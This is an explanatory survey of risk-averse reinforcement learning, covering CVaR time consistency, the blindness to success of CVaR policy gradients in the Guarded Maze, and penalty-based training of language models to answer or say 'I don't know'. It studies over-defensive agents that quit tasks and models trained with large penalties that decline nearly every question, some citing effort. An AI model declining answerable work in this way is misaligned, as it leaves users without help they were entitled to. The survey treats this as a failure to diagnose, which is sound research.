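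### Risk over the whole episode or at each step

The formulas above measure the risk of a whole episode from its start. If an agent recalculates the risk partway through, it may abandon its plan. Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. The agent makes a first move that leads to a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and to a second choice with probability 0.1. The second choice is between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a reward of −2 with probability 0.1.

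At the start, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second choice. These episodes average 0.7 if it plans to gamble there and 0 if it plans to take the certain 0, so it plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second choice and applies CVaR again with α = 0.1, it considers only the worst tenth of outcomes from there. The gamble is now worth −2, so the agent takes the 0.

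One solution is to adjust α as the episode goes on so that the agent keeps to its original plan. In the example, the probability of reaching the second choice was 0.1, so α rises from 0.1 to 1 and the agent judges the gamble by its average outcome. In longer tasks it is hard to work out how α should change, as *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging* points out.

Another solution is to measure risk step by step. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) gives the formula, in which ρ is the risk measure and R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards:

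$$\rho\bigl[R_0 + \gamma\,\rho[R_1 + \gamma\,\rho[R_2 + \dots]]\bigr]$$

Applying the risk measure at each step keeps the agent from changing its plan partway through. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the best policy then depends only on the current state, not on a running total. But the caution compounds from step to step. With α = 0.5, the agent judges a plan as if the worse half of the possibilities came up every time. Over ten steps, those outcomes have a combined probability of about one in a thousand.

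Gagne and Dayan add a remote danger to their example, a loss of 5 whose probability at the start is only 1 in 10,000. With α = 0.1 at each step, the agent treats that loss as certain and accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid it.

They also compare three agents in a small grid. Leaving on the right, at the goal, earns 3. Leaving on the left means quitting and costs 2, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Any move may push the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the three agents behave as follows:

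- The agent that keeps to its original plan heads for the goal from every square.
- The agent that recalculates CVaR over the rest of the episode sets out for the goal, but turns back to quit if it gets pushed down.
- The agent that measures risk step by step quits immediately.

At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behave more alike. A designer whose agent gives up should check how the software applies the risk measure, because the same α can produce an agent that finishes the task or one that never starts it.

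*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* argues that people usually care about the risk of a whole process, and that step-by-step risk measures are short-sighted and hard to estimate. This is a good argument for judging a game or a trip as a whole. But if the agent's situation starts afresh partway through, such as when a new passenger gets into a car, it makes sense to recalculate the risk from that point.

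With exponential utility, an agent doesn't change its plan partway through an episode if rewards aren't discounted. The rewards collected so far multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't change the options' ranking. With discounting, later rewards are smaller and the agent becomes less cautious about them. At γ = 0.99, a risk parameter of 1 at the start of an episode is equivalent to one of about 0.37 after 100 steps. The agent would plan to accept a gamble at step 100 that it would refuse at the start.

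### Seeking risk to correct an over-cautious agent

A risk-seeking objective favours policies with a chance of a very good result. One way to produce it is to give good and bad surprises different weights. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, built this into PPO and called the result RPPO. At each step, the algorithm compares what happened with the value it had estimated:

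$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The update multiplies the prediction error δ by τ when δ is positive and by 1 − τ when it is negative. The agent is risk-neutral at τ = 0.5, more risk-averse at lower values, and more risk-seeking at higher ones.

In the attack-or-hold game, this weighting is the same as replacing L with L(1 − τ)/τ. If the designers trained at L = 4 but the true L is 1, setting τ to 0.8 corrects the mistake exactly. If the true L is 4, the same setting makes the agent reckless, because it acts as if L were 1. Lowering L directly would be simpler than changing τ. In longer tasks, the correction is no longer exact because the weighting applies at every step.

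The first test of RPPO used a 4-by-4 grid where the agent had 25 steps to reach a flag. Reaching the flag added 1 to the reward, each step in water subtracted 1, and half the time a strong wind pushed the agent in a random direction. Agents took the longest route, well away from the water, when τ was between 0.2 and 0.4, and the shortest route, along the water's edge, when τ was 0.8 or 0.9. With τ at 0.1, they were so cautious that they didn't always reach the flag.

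The same pattern appeared in two competitive games. In a simple volleyball game, an agent with τ = 0.9 positioned itself to hit the ball low and hard, while one with τ = 0.1 focused on returning it. In a game where two simulated four-legged robots wrestle, an agent with τ = 0.7 attacked repeatedly, while one with τ = 0.3 spread its legs and lowered its body to stay in place.

The main experiment trained five agents together, starting with values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9. When an agent did badly, it copied a better one and changed the copied τ by up to 0.2 in either direction. The researchers trained three times with each method and kept the strongest agent. The table shows how often the agent from this method beat those from four other methods over 200 games.

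| Opponent's training method | Volleyball | Wrestling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 64% | 67% |
| Self-play with a population of agents | 56% | 63% |
| DvD, which rewards agents for behaving differently | 48% | 54% |
| PSRO, which keeps adding best responses to a pool of policies | 53% | 53% |

With 200 games, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The method clearly beat ordinary self-play in both games and clearly beat the population of agents in wrestling, but the other results are consistent with an even match. The population also contained cautious agents, so the gain may have come more from variety among opponents than from boldness. The experiment didn't test whether a higher τ can correct the passivity caused by a heavy penalty.

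Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether exponential utility can help an agent stop favoring a suboptimal action. Their agent chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards, the best of which earned 1, and started out strongly preferring one that earned 0.6. It kept choosing that action when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was 4 or more, although very large values slowed learning. They also trained language models on mathematics with a risk-seeking objective. The models became more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts, and their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

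Each action in the 100-action test always earned the same reward, so seeking risk could help the agent explore without changing which action was best. In a game of chance, seeking risk can change the best policy. In the attack-or-hold game with L = 4, an attack with a 5% chance of success loses 3.75 on average, but an agent with β = 4 values it at 0.25, which is more than holding is worth.

Designers can limit this danger by seeking risk only early in training. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) proposes this for teams of agents, starting with a risk-seeking objective and gradually going back to the average return. For example, in the two-agent game from Grześ, a first agent with β = 1 values the risky branch (10 or −10) at about 9.3 while its partner still acts at random. The first agent prefers this to the safe 9, so it chooses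 the risky branch and gives its partner time to learn.

Like a gradually rising penalty, this helps an agent that stopped exploring too soon, but not one whose final training penalty is too high.

An agent can explore boldly while learning a risk-averse policy. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that risk aversion makes agents explore too cautiously and sometimes keeps them from reaching the goal. Their method explores with a separate policy based on high estimates of reward and low estimates of harm for uncertain actions. The method gives harm more weight when the estimated harm exceeds the safety limit and less when it is below.

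## Training a risk-averse agent that still learns from success

Training an agent to maximize CVaR doesn't guarantee that it will find the policy with the best CVaR. The usual method learns only from the worst episodes in each batch, so an agent can succeed repeatedly and learn nothing from those successes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this *blindness to success*.

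### The standard update

The CVaR policy gradient is a variant of the basic policy-gradient update. One training step goes as follows:

1. The agent plays N episodes with its current policy.
2. The algorithm sorts the episodes by return and finds q, the highest return among the worst αN.
3. It discards all the other episodes.
4. It makes the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return R falls below q.

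As a formula, the change in the policy's parameters is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} (R_i - q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

With 400 episodes per step and α = 0.05, the CVaR learner uses only the 20 worst episodes and discards the other 380. A risk-neutral learner would use all 400, so the CVaR learner needs 20 times as many episodes for the same amount of usable data. In the episodes it uses, the return R never exceeds the α-quantile q, so R − q is never positive and the update never directly makes an action more likely. Good actions gain probability only because others lose it.

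If the worst returns are all equal, each of them equals q, so every term in the sum is zero and the policy doesn't change. This happens easily in tasks with only a few possible returns. For example, a beginner in the attack-or-hold game that attacks half the time in every situation loses 25% of its episodes, so a batch of 400 contains about 100 losses, all with a return of −L. The worst 20 episodes are all losses, so the update is zero and the agent doesn't even learn to avoid the most hopeless attacks.

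Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent is very unlikely to escape from such a position by luck. Suppose the worst fraction β of a policy's returns are identical, and β is larger than α. The probability of escaping within n training steps is then at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

In their example, with α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per step, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million.

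The beginner in the attack-or-hold game matches these numbers exactly. Its policy gets a nonzero update only if a batch has fewer than 20 losses, and a typical batch has about 100. Until such a batch occurs, the policy stays the same, so the odds don't change from one batch to the next. Larger batches make a nonzero update even less likely, because the share of losses then stays closer to 25%.

The theorem is not very informative when β is only slightly larger than α. It also assumes that a zero update leaves the policy unchanged, but many training algorithms use momentum, which keeps moving the policy in the direction of earlier updates for a while. Greenberg and colleagues found that momentum wasn't enough to free the agent in their test.

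With α at 0.5, the beginner would get a signal. The worst 200 episodes would contain about 100 losses and 100 draws, and the beginner would learn from the losses to attack less. It would end up holding everywhere, because holding has the better pooled CVaR at L = 4, and no training method can correct that. Before changing the training method, designers should check that some policy that does the task has a better CVaR than one that avoids it.

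### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a test called the Guarded Maze, in which an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is there, and an agent that crosses the zone loses a random number of points, 32 on average. The agent can't tell beforehand whether it will meet the guard.

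The fee averages 6.4 points over all episodes, which is less than the points lost to the extra steps on the long path, so the short path is better on average. But in the worst 5% of short-path episodes the fee averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

The agents trained for 250 steps of 400 episodes each. At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. Agents trained with the standard CVaR method soon learned to avoid the short path, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th step. Those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the agents never learned from them.

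After about ten batches, the worst 5% usually contained only episodes in which the agent met neither the guard nor the target. These episodes all had a return of −32, so the update was zero. The trained agent never went to the target.

| Training method | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
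| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard agent was right to avoid the short path, since even doing nothing has a better CVaR. It was over-defensive only because it also avoided the long path. A developer who compared it only with the risk-neutral agent would see CVaR improve from −63 to −32 and might call the training a success.

Greenberg and colleagues also tried distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns. Two versions that chose actions by CVaR each averaged −32 as well, so the problem isn't confined to policy gradients.

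A developer can detect this kind of stall by counting how many episodes in each batch have a return strictly below q. If the count stays at zero while some episodes succeed, the agent has stopped learning even though better behavior is available.

### Good play in bad conditions

A low return can come from bad conditions, such as an expensive guard, or from bad decisions. Greenberg and colleagues designed CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk) to give the agent more practice in bad conditions while still letting it learn from good decisions. It has two parts.

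The first part, *soft risk*, starts with risk-neutral training and gradually tightens the objective. At step m of M, the algorithm uses the worst fraction

$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right)$$

In the maze, this fraction was about 0.53 after 100 steps and reached 0.05 after 200. The idea resembles a gradually rising failure penalty.

The second part makes hard conditions more common in training. In the maze, it controls the guard's probability and average fee. One fifth of each batch keeps the original settings, so the agent still trains on the normal maze. For the remaining episodes, the algorithm moves the settings toward those that produced the worst returns. It requires no information about what the settings mean, and the agent never observes them.

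Each part failed by itself in the maze:

- With soft risk alone, the agent learned the short path, which is the best choice while training is close to risk-neutral. By the time the objective was strict enough to rule that path out, the agent no longer tried the long one.
- With harder conditions alone, the algorithm still learned only from the worst 5% of episodes, so it was as blind to success as before.

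With both parts, long-path episodes counted from the beginning, and frequent high fees made the short path less attractive.

The algorithm gives less weight to episodes from conditions it has made more common, which complicates this explanation. Exact weights would restore the original odds on average, so they would favor the short path again early in training. But Greenberg and colleagues keep every weight between 1/5 and 5, which can leave the highest fees with more influence than their true frequency justifies. This limit may partly explain why the combination works.

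Starting from a policy trained on average returns didn't help the standard method either, because that policy had already learned the short path. A competent policy is a good starting point only if its way of succeeding also scores well under the final objective.

CeSoR also did better in two other simulations, both with α = 0.01. In the first, a car had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds as closely as possible without a collision. The leader braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the other methods. It kept slightly more distance than the risk-neutral agent and avoided all of that agent's rare accidents. The standard CVaR agent stayed too far back, and its cost in the worst 1% was higher than even the risk-neutral agent's.

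In the second simulation, an agent decided how many computer servers to run. Sudden peaks in demand came about once in 72 one-hour episodes. The risk-neutral agent normally ran four servers and CeSoR ran five, and both added more when a peak came. The standard CVaR agent ran eight all the time. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and 17% lower than the standard CVaR agent's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's but 33% lower than the standard CVaR agent's. Running eight servers all the time was clearly over-defensive, since CeSoR had lower costs both on average and in the worst episodes.

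The published error ranges measure variation across test episodes, not across repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how reliably CeSoR would reproduce these gains. CeSoR also requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere, for instance by collecting driving data at dangerous hours. In a competitive game, designers could treat the choice of opponent as a condition. They would need to include some ordinary opponents, since Sony's racing agents learned to stay away from other cars when they trained only against aggressive ones.

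### Using every episode

Later methods try to avoid blindness to success without controlling the conditions. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all episodes but counts any return R above a cap C as C. The agent maximizes the average of min(R, C), so very good episodes can't make up for very bad ones.

They prove that maximizing the average return, with each episode's return capped at C, gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if C equals the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns. This quantile separates the policy's worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. No policy can have a higher average return over its worst fraction α of episodes than the CVaR-optimal one, and the cap limits every policy to at most C in each remaining episode. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximizes the capped average must reach them too.

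Designers don't know this cap in advance, so the algorithm moves C toward the current policy's α-quantile after each batch. If an agent in the Guarded Maze has stopped trying to reach the target, the cap could fall to −32, and an episode that reached the target would again count the same as one that went nowhere. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for C slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. With C at a minimum of −10, an episode that reaches the target with a return of at least −10 counts for 22 points more than one that goes nowhere.

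This assumes that some policy beats doing nothing. In the attack-or-hold game with L = 4, no policy does on pooled CVaR at α = 0.05. A cap of c makes a win worth only c, so an attack in the best situation earns 0.95c − 0.2 on average. A minimum cap of 0.1 is harmless, but with any cap above about 0.21 the agent attacks even though holding scores better on its objective.

One of Mead and colleagues' tests is a betting game in which an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything every time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but leaves the agent with nothing in 74% of games. Betting nothing always leaves it with 16. A good risk-averse policy has to bet somewhere between these extremes. Across their tests, Mead and colleagues report consistently better results with their method than with risk-neutral PPO, the standard CVaR policy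 gradient and a PPO version of it. They didn't compare it with CeSoR, but they object that CeSoR's risk-neutral start can trap an agent in the wrong policy, as happened to soft risk alone in the maze.

Luo and Delage add a second update to the standard CVaR policy gradient to raise the return's quantiles up to α. CVaR is the average of those quantiles, so raising them also raises CVaR. An algorithm can learn quantiles step by step from all the episodes in a batch, including the good ones. The second update can fade out during training, leaving only the standard one at the end. It is not known whether the quantile update would always converge by itself.

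Researchers compared five CVaR methods on the same three tasks, with ten training runs for each. Each task had a safe option and a noisy one. The options were paths in a maze, landing areas for a spacecraft, or positions for a cart balancing a pole. *Predictive CVaR* reweights rewards by the estimated chance that the episode will end among the worst. The *mixture* method combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one.

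| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Spacecraft, α = 0.2 | Pole, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Learned no reasonable policy | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, but mostly chose the safe option |
| Predictive CVaR | Improved, then failed | Learned no reasonable policy | High return, but often took the noisy option |
| Return capping | High return, safe path in only some runs | High return, but often took the noisy option | High return, but often took the noisy option |
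| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard |
| Quantile gradients | Quickly learned the safe path | High return, almost always safe | High return and safe |

Even with the correct cap, return capping didn't always find the safe path in the maze. But this comparison used a simpler training algorithm than Mead and colleagues' PPO, which may have put return capping at a disadvantage. The batches were also small, at 20 episodes each, so with α = 0.1 the standard method kept only two episodes per step.

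Luo and Delage left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment's randomness. They also left out two simulated running robots, which could earn high returns by wandering near the starting point. On such a task, a good CVaR score would be weak evidence that the agent was doing what the designers wanted.

### Spreading the reward over the episode

The threshold method for CVaR, described earlier, penalizes the agent for a shortfall only at the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes each increase in the shortfall as it happens.

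Let z be how far the agent is above the threshold, with a negative z meaning that it has already fallen below. After an ordinary reward r, the new reward is

$$\tilde r = \max(-z, 0) - \max(-(z+r), 0)$$

For example, if an agent is 5 points above its threshold and incurs a penalty of 10, it ends up 5 points below the threshold, so its new reward for that step is −5.

These rewards are potential-based, with the negative of the current shortfall as the potential, so they leave the best policy unchanged. Without discounting, they also equal the per-step rewards from return capping when the cap equals the threshold. Mead and colleagues adjust one cap during training, while Muni and colleagues learn a policy for every threshold on a grid and then choose the best threshold for any given α.

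The learning algorithm provably converges, and a finer grid provably brings the result closer to the best possible CVaR. The error bound is inversely proportional to α, so very strict objectives (small α) need a finer grid.

The test is a small grid in which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 thresholds, one training run gave policies for values of α from 0.01 to 1. At small values of α, these policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. At an α between about 0.5 and 0.6, the robot switched to a longer route with less risk from craters. Seeing where behavior changes can help designers choose α, since any value between two of these points gives the same policy.

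The main experiments don't include CeSoR or return capping. The method has so far run only on problems small enough that it can store a value for every state, action and threshold. Larger tasks would need a neural network, which the convergence proof doesn't cover.

### Adjusting the training as it runs

In *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, Wu, Lei and Huang (2026) apply CVaR at every step rather than to the whole episode, so their results don't show whether the method would prevent blindness to success in the Guarded Maze.

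Wu and colleagues' algorithm has to estimate a threshold for bad losses before it can estimate CVaR. When it averages the worst fifth of losses, an error of 1 in the threshold can cause an error of 4 in the value that the agent learns from. Wu and colleagues adjust the size of the updates during training to keep these errors small. For the first 60% of training, the agent also takes whichever action it has updated least in the current state, then favors the actions that look best. This rule could help a defensive agent too, because it prevents the agent from giving up on an action after a few early losses.

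Tests of the method on daily Bitcoin trading used 20 training runs and the same number of samples as a version with fixed settings. The average inconsistency among the value estimates, a measure of unfinished learning, fell from 1.22 to 0.19. On later market data, the trained policy returned 23.6% after transaction costs, less than the 35.4% from buying and holding Bitcoin, but its volatility was much lower, at 9.6% compared with 47.9%.

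A trader can also achieve low volatility by buying very little. Putting a fifth of the money into Bitcoin and keeping the rest in cash would have produced roughly the same volatility as the trained policy, but a return of only about 7%. The policy therefore did better than simply holding a small amount of Bitcoin, at least over this one market period.

### Exploring under a limit on the worst costs

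Some designers limit the average cost of the worst episodes and enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. An agent trained this way can also get stuck. McCarthy and colleagues tested whether their optimistic exploration policy prevents this, using a version of the Guarded Maze that counts safety costs separately from rewards.

The short path had a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always had a cost of 4. The average cost over the worst 5% of episodes could not exceed 5. The guard was present 15% of the time, so the short path's average cost over all episodes was 4.7, which is below 5, but its average over the worst 5% was 20. The long path was therefore the only acceptable way to the target. The table shows how many of ten training runs found it.

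| Training method | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average cost | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on the worst costs | 6 | 3 |
| The same limit, with optimistic exploration | 10 | 8 |

The agents with a limit on average cost always took the short path. When the ordinary risk-averse agents failed, they took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents overestimated the long path's cost and so explored it too little. With ten runs per setting, neither improvement is conclusive by itself, but both are in the same direction. The researchers also had to add a small bonus in one corner of the maze to draw agents toward the long path, so the agents had help besides optimism.

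The gains were smaller in tasks where the ordinary agent didn't get stuck. In a simulated navigation task, optimistic exploration raised the average reward from 32.1 to 32.8 under the stricter of two risk settings, a difference well within the variation between runs. In a building-energy simulation, it improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299, while the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes rose only from 700 to 703, still below the limit of 720.

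The method doesn't guarantee safety during training. It aims only for a policy that is safe once training is over.

### Which methods met on the same task

| Method | What it requires | Methods it was tested against |
|---|---|---|
| CeSoR | Some control over training conditions | Risk-neutral methods, standard CVaR policy gradient, distributional methods |
| Return capping | A cap, with a minimum above the score for doing nothing | Risk-neutral PPO and two versions of the standard CVaR method |
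| Quantile gradients | A network that estimates quantiles of the return | Standard CVaR policy gradient, predictive CVaR, return capping, mixture |
| Reward redistribution | A small set of states and actions | A risk-neutral policy |
| Adaptive training budgets | A small set of states, and CVaR at each step | The same algorithm with fixed settings |
| Optimistic exploration | A limit on costs | One risk-neutral and one risk-averse method with the same limit |

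Of these six methods, only return capping and quantile gradients have been compared directly with each other. Several papers use a guarded maze, but the mazes differ too much to rank the methods by their scores. Greenberg and colleagues' guard charges a fee, Luo and Delage's risky square adds noise that is as likely to help as to hurt, and McCarthy and colleagues keep costs out of the reward. Mead and colleagues made their two versions harder than the originals.

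A designer with a simulator can compare CeSoR with one of the methods that use every episode by training each several times on the actual task. The comparison should report the engagement rate alongside CVaR, because the standard agent in the Guarded Maze improved its CVaR by giving up.

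## Language models penalised for wrong answers

Designers can use the same three rewards as in the attack-or-hold game to train a language model to answer questions. The model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining (usually by replying "I don't know") and −L for a wrong answer. Declining corresponds to the defensive move, accuracy on the answered questions to the win rate, and the share of questions answered to the engagement rate.

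By the earlier formula for setting the penalty, L = t/(1 − t) makes an answer worth giving exactly when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests for language models state both t and the penalty in the instructions for each question. (The paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answers worthwhile above a confidence of 0.67.)

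Kalai and colleagues blame current tests for encouraging hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer, L, is then 0, so the best policy is to guess every time. They consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, which varies with the application and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary confidence targets as long as the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a public test, but a designer who knows how people will use a model can still set L from the harm a wrong answer does.

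### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether models adjust when a prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompts allowed "I don't know" and set the penalty at 1, 5, 25 or 100, and a control version mentioned no penalty.

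No model declined to answer any of the 1,273 medical questions at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, the losses from wrong answers exceed the gains from correct ones even at a 6% error rate. On one school mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then gave a wrong answer.

Stating a penalty had more effect on the graduate-level questions. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, at which it should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond better.

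### Training with a penalty of 1

Training changes behaviour much more. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG test questions when it could consult retrieved documents. The two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including declining to answer.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
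|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three-valued reward, L = 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The three-valued reward halved the number of wrong answers compared with the two-valued reward, but produced 3.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. It is better overall if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

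The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Declining earns 0, so it becomes more likely when the group's average is below 0. If the group contains c correct and w wrong responses, this happens when

$$\frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The algorithm therefore compares the model's success rate on the question with the break-even probability. If three of eight responses are correct, one is wrong and four decline, the success rate among attempted answers is 75%. Declining therefore becomes less likely at L = 1 and more likely at L = 4.

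If all eight responses decline to answer, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that has stopped answering can get stuck this way, like the CVaR learner whose worst episodes all had the same return.

GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, this division cancels the penalty size L, so a wrong answer has the same effect at L = 10 as at L = 1. L matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. If raising L changes little, it is worth checking for this. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

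Wei and colleagues also kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for declining, D. The break-even probability is then (1 + D)/2, the same as when the reward for declining is 0 and the penalty is (1 + D)/(1 − D).

| Reward for declining | Equivalent L | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

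They conclude that a reward of 0.5 makes the model decline too often. But their measure of success subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which favours a model trained at L = 1. If a wrong answer instead cancels three correct ones, the model with the reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 0.031 per question compared with −0.016.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) uses the same kind of reward on medical and mathematical questions. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, it varies the reward for declining from −0.95 to 0.3, so the equivalent penalties for wrong answers are at most about 1.9.

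Even at L = 1, a model may decline nearly every question. The Qwen model that Wei and colleagues trained declined 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several steps of reasoning, when it had no retrieved documents. This caution was warranted, because the model was right on only about 40% of the questions it did answer and would have done better at L = 1 to decline those too.

### Training with larger penalties

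Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. They tested penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model almost never declined to answer and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones.

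With a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, the model at first nearly stopped answering, declining 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 of 312 training steps. By step 300, it declined 10% of the easy puzzles and still more than 95% of the hard ones.

The paper reports that the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining everything, although a figure caption in the appendix says correct answers settled between 40% and 70% across the penalties. If the collapse did happen, training failed to find a much better policy, which was to answer many of the puzzles. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earned an average of 0.559 when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while declining everything earns 0.

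A second penalty may have contributed. Responses that were badly formatted or longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) lost half of L, or 10 points at L = 20. Before training, about 90% of the model's responses to hard puzzles and 25% of those to easy ones exceeded the limit. A short "I don't know" avoided this penalty, so the model had an incentive to refuse before it had learned to keep its reasoning short. In 59% of the 44 refusals the researchers examined, the model mentioned the time or effort involved.

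The same team trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a mathematics test. The table shows results on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| L in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
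| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Each increase in the penalty raises accuracy on the questions the model answers, but later increases remove more correct answers for each error avoided. Raising L from 0 to 1 removes about five wrong answers per 100 attempts and less than one correct answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes about 2.5 wrong answers and 19 correct ones, or between seven and eight correct answers for each error avoided. This second increase is worthwhile if one error offsets ten correct answers, but not if it offsets only five.

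Training with a penalty higher or lower than the one used in scoring can hurt a model's results. In a separate test with one attempt per problem, scored at L = 1, the model trained at L = 10 averaged 0.615 per problem, while the model trained at L = 1 averaged 0.818. When scored at L = 10, the model trained without a penalty averaged −0.202, which is worse than declining every problem.

Large penalties also require accurate grading. Between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation. If the grader used in training makes such mistakes, a correct answer sometimes receives a reward of −L. At L = 99 the break-even probability is 0.99, so if the grader rejects 1% of correct answers, even a perfect model does no better on average by answering than by abstaining.

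Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model could perform best at every penalty if the prompt stated the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model on MATH by stating a randomly chosen penalty in the prompt for each problem. The share of problems the model declined varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately for each penalty. The single model also did slightly worse than one trained at the average penalty of 3.6. For now, training a separate model for each penalty seems more reliable.

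A designer can also ask a model again after it declines. On the logic puzzles, asking the model trained at L = 1 up to 64 times raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. The share of puzzles it neither answered correctly nor declined rose from 3% to 7%. If all of those count as errors, asking again is worthwhile only while L is below 3.75, because it undoes some of the caution the model learned from the penalty.

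### Separating the penalty from poor calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An underconfident model declines too often even when L is correct. One way to find out why a model declines too often is to make it answer the questions it declined, as in the forced-attack test.

Suppose those answers are right 80% of the time and the true L is 3, which gives a break-even probability of 0.75, so the model should have answered. If the designers trained it at L = 9, where the break-even probability is 0.9, the penalty explains the refusals. If they trained it at L = 3, the penalty was right and the model's confidence was too low. As in that test, the designers should look at easy and hard questions separately.

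Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison of direct training with the penalty and RLCR gives an example of poor calibration. RLCR trains a model to state its confidence with each answer and rewards it for being both correct and well calibrated. The researchers let the RLCR model answer only when its stated confidence reached the break-even probability. At L = 10, it answered 45% of the MATH problems, while the model trained directly with the penalty answered 66%. Both gave wrong answers to just under 3% of all the problems.

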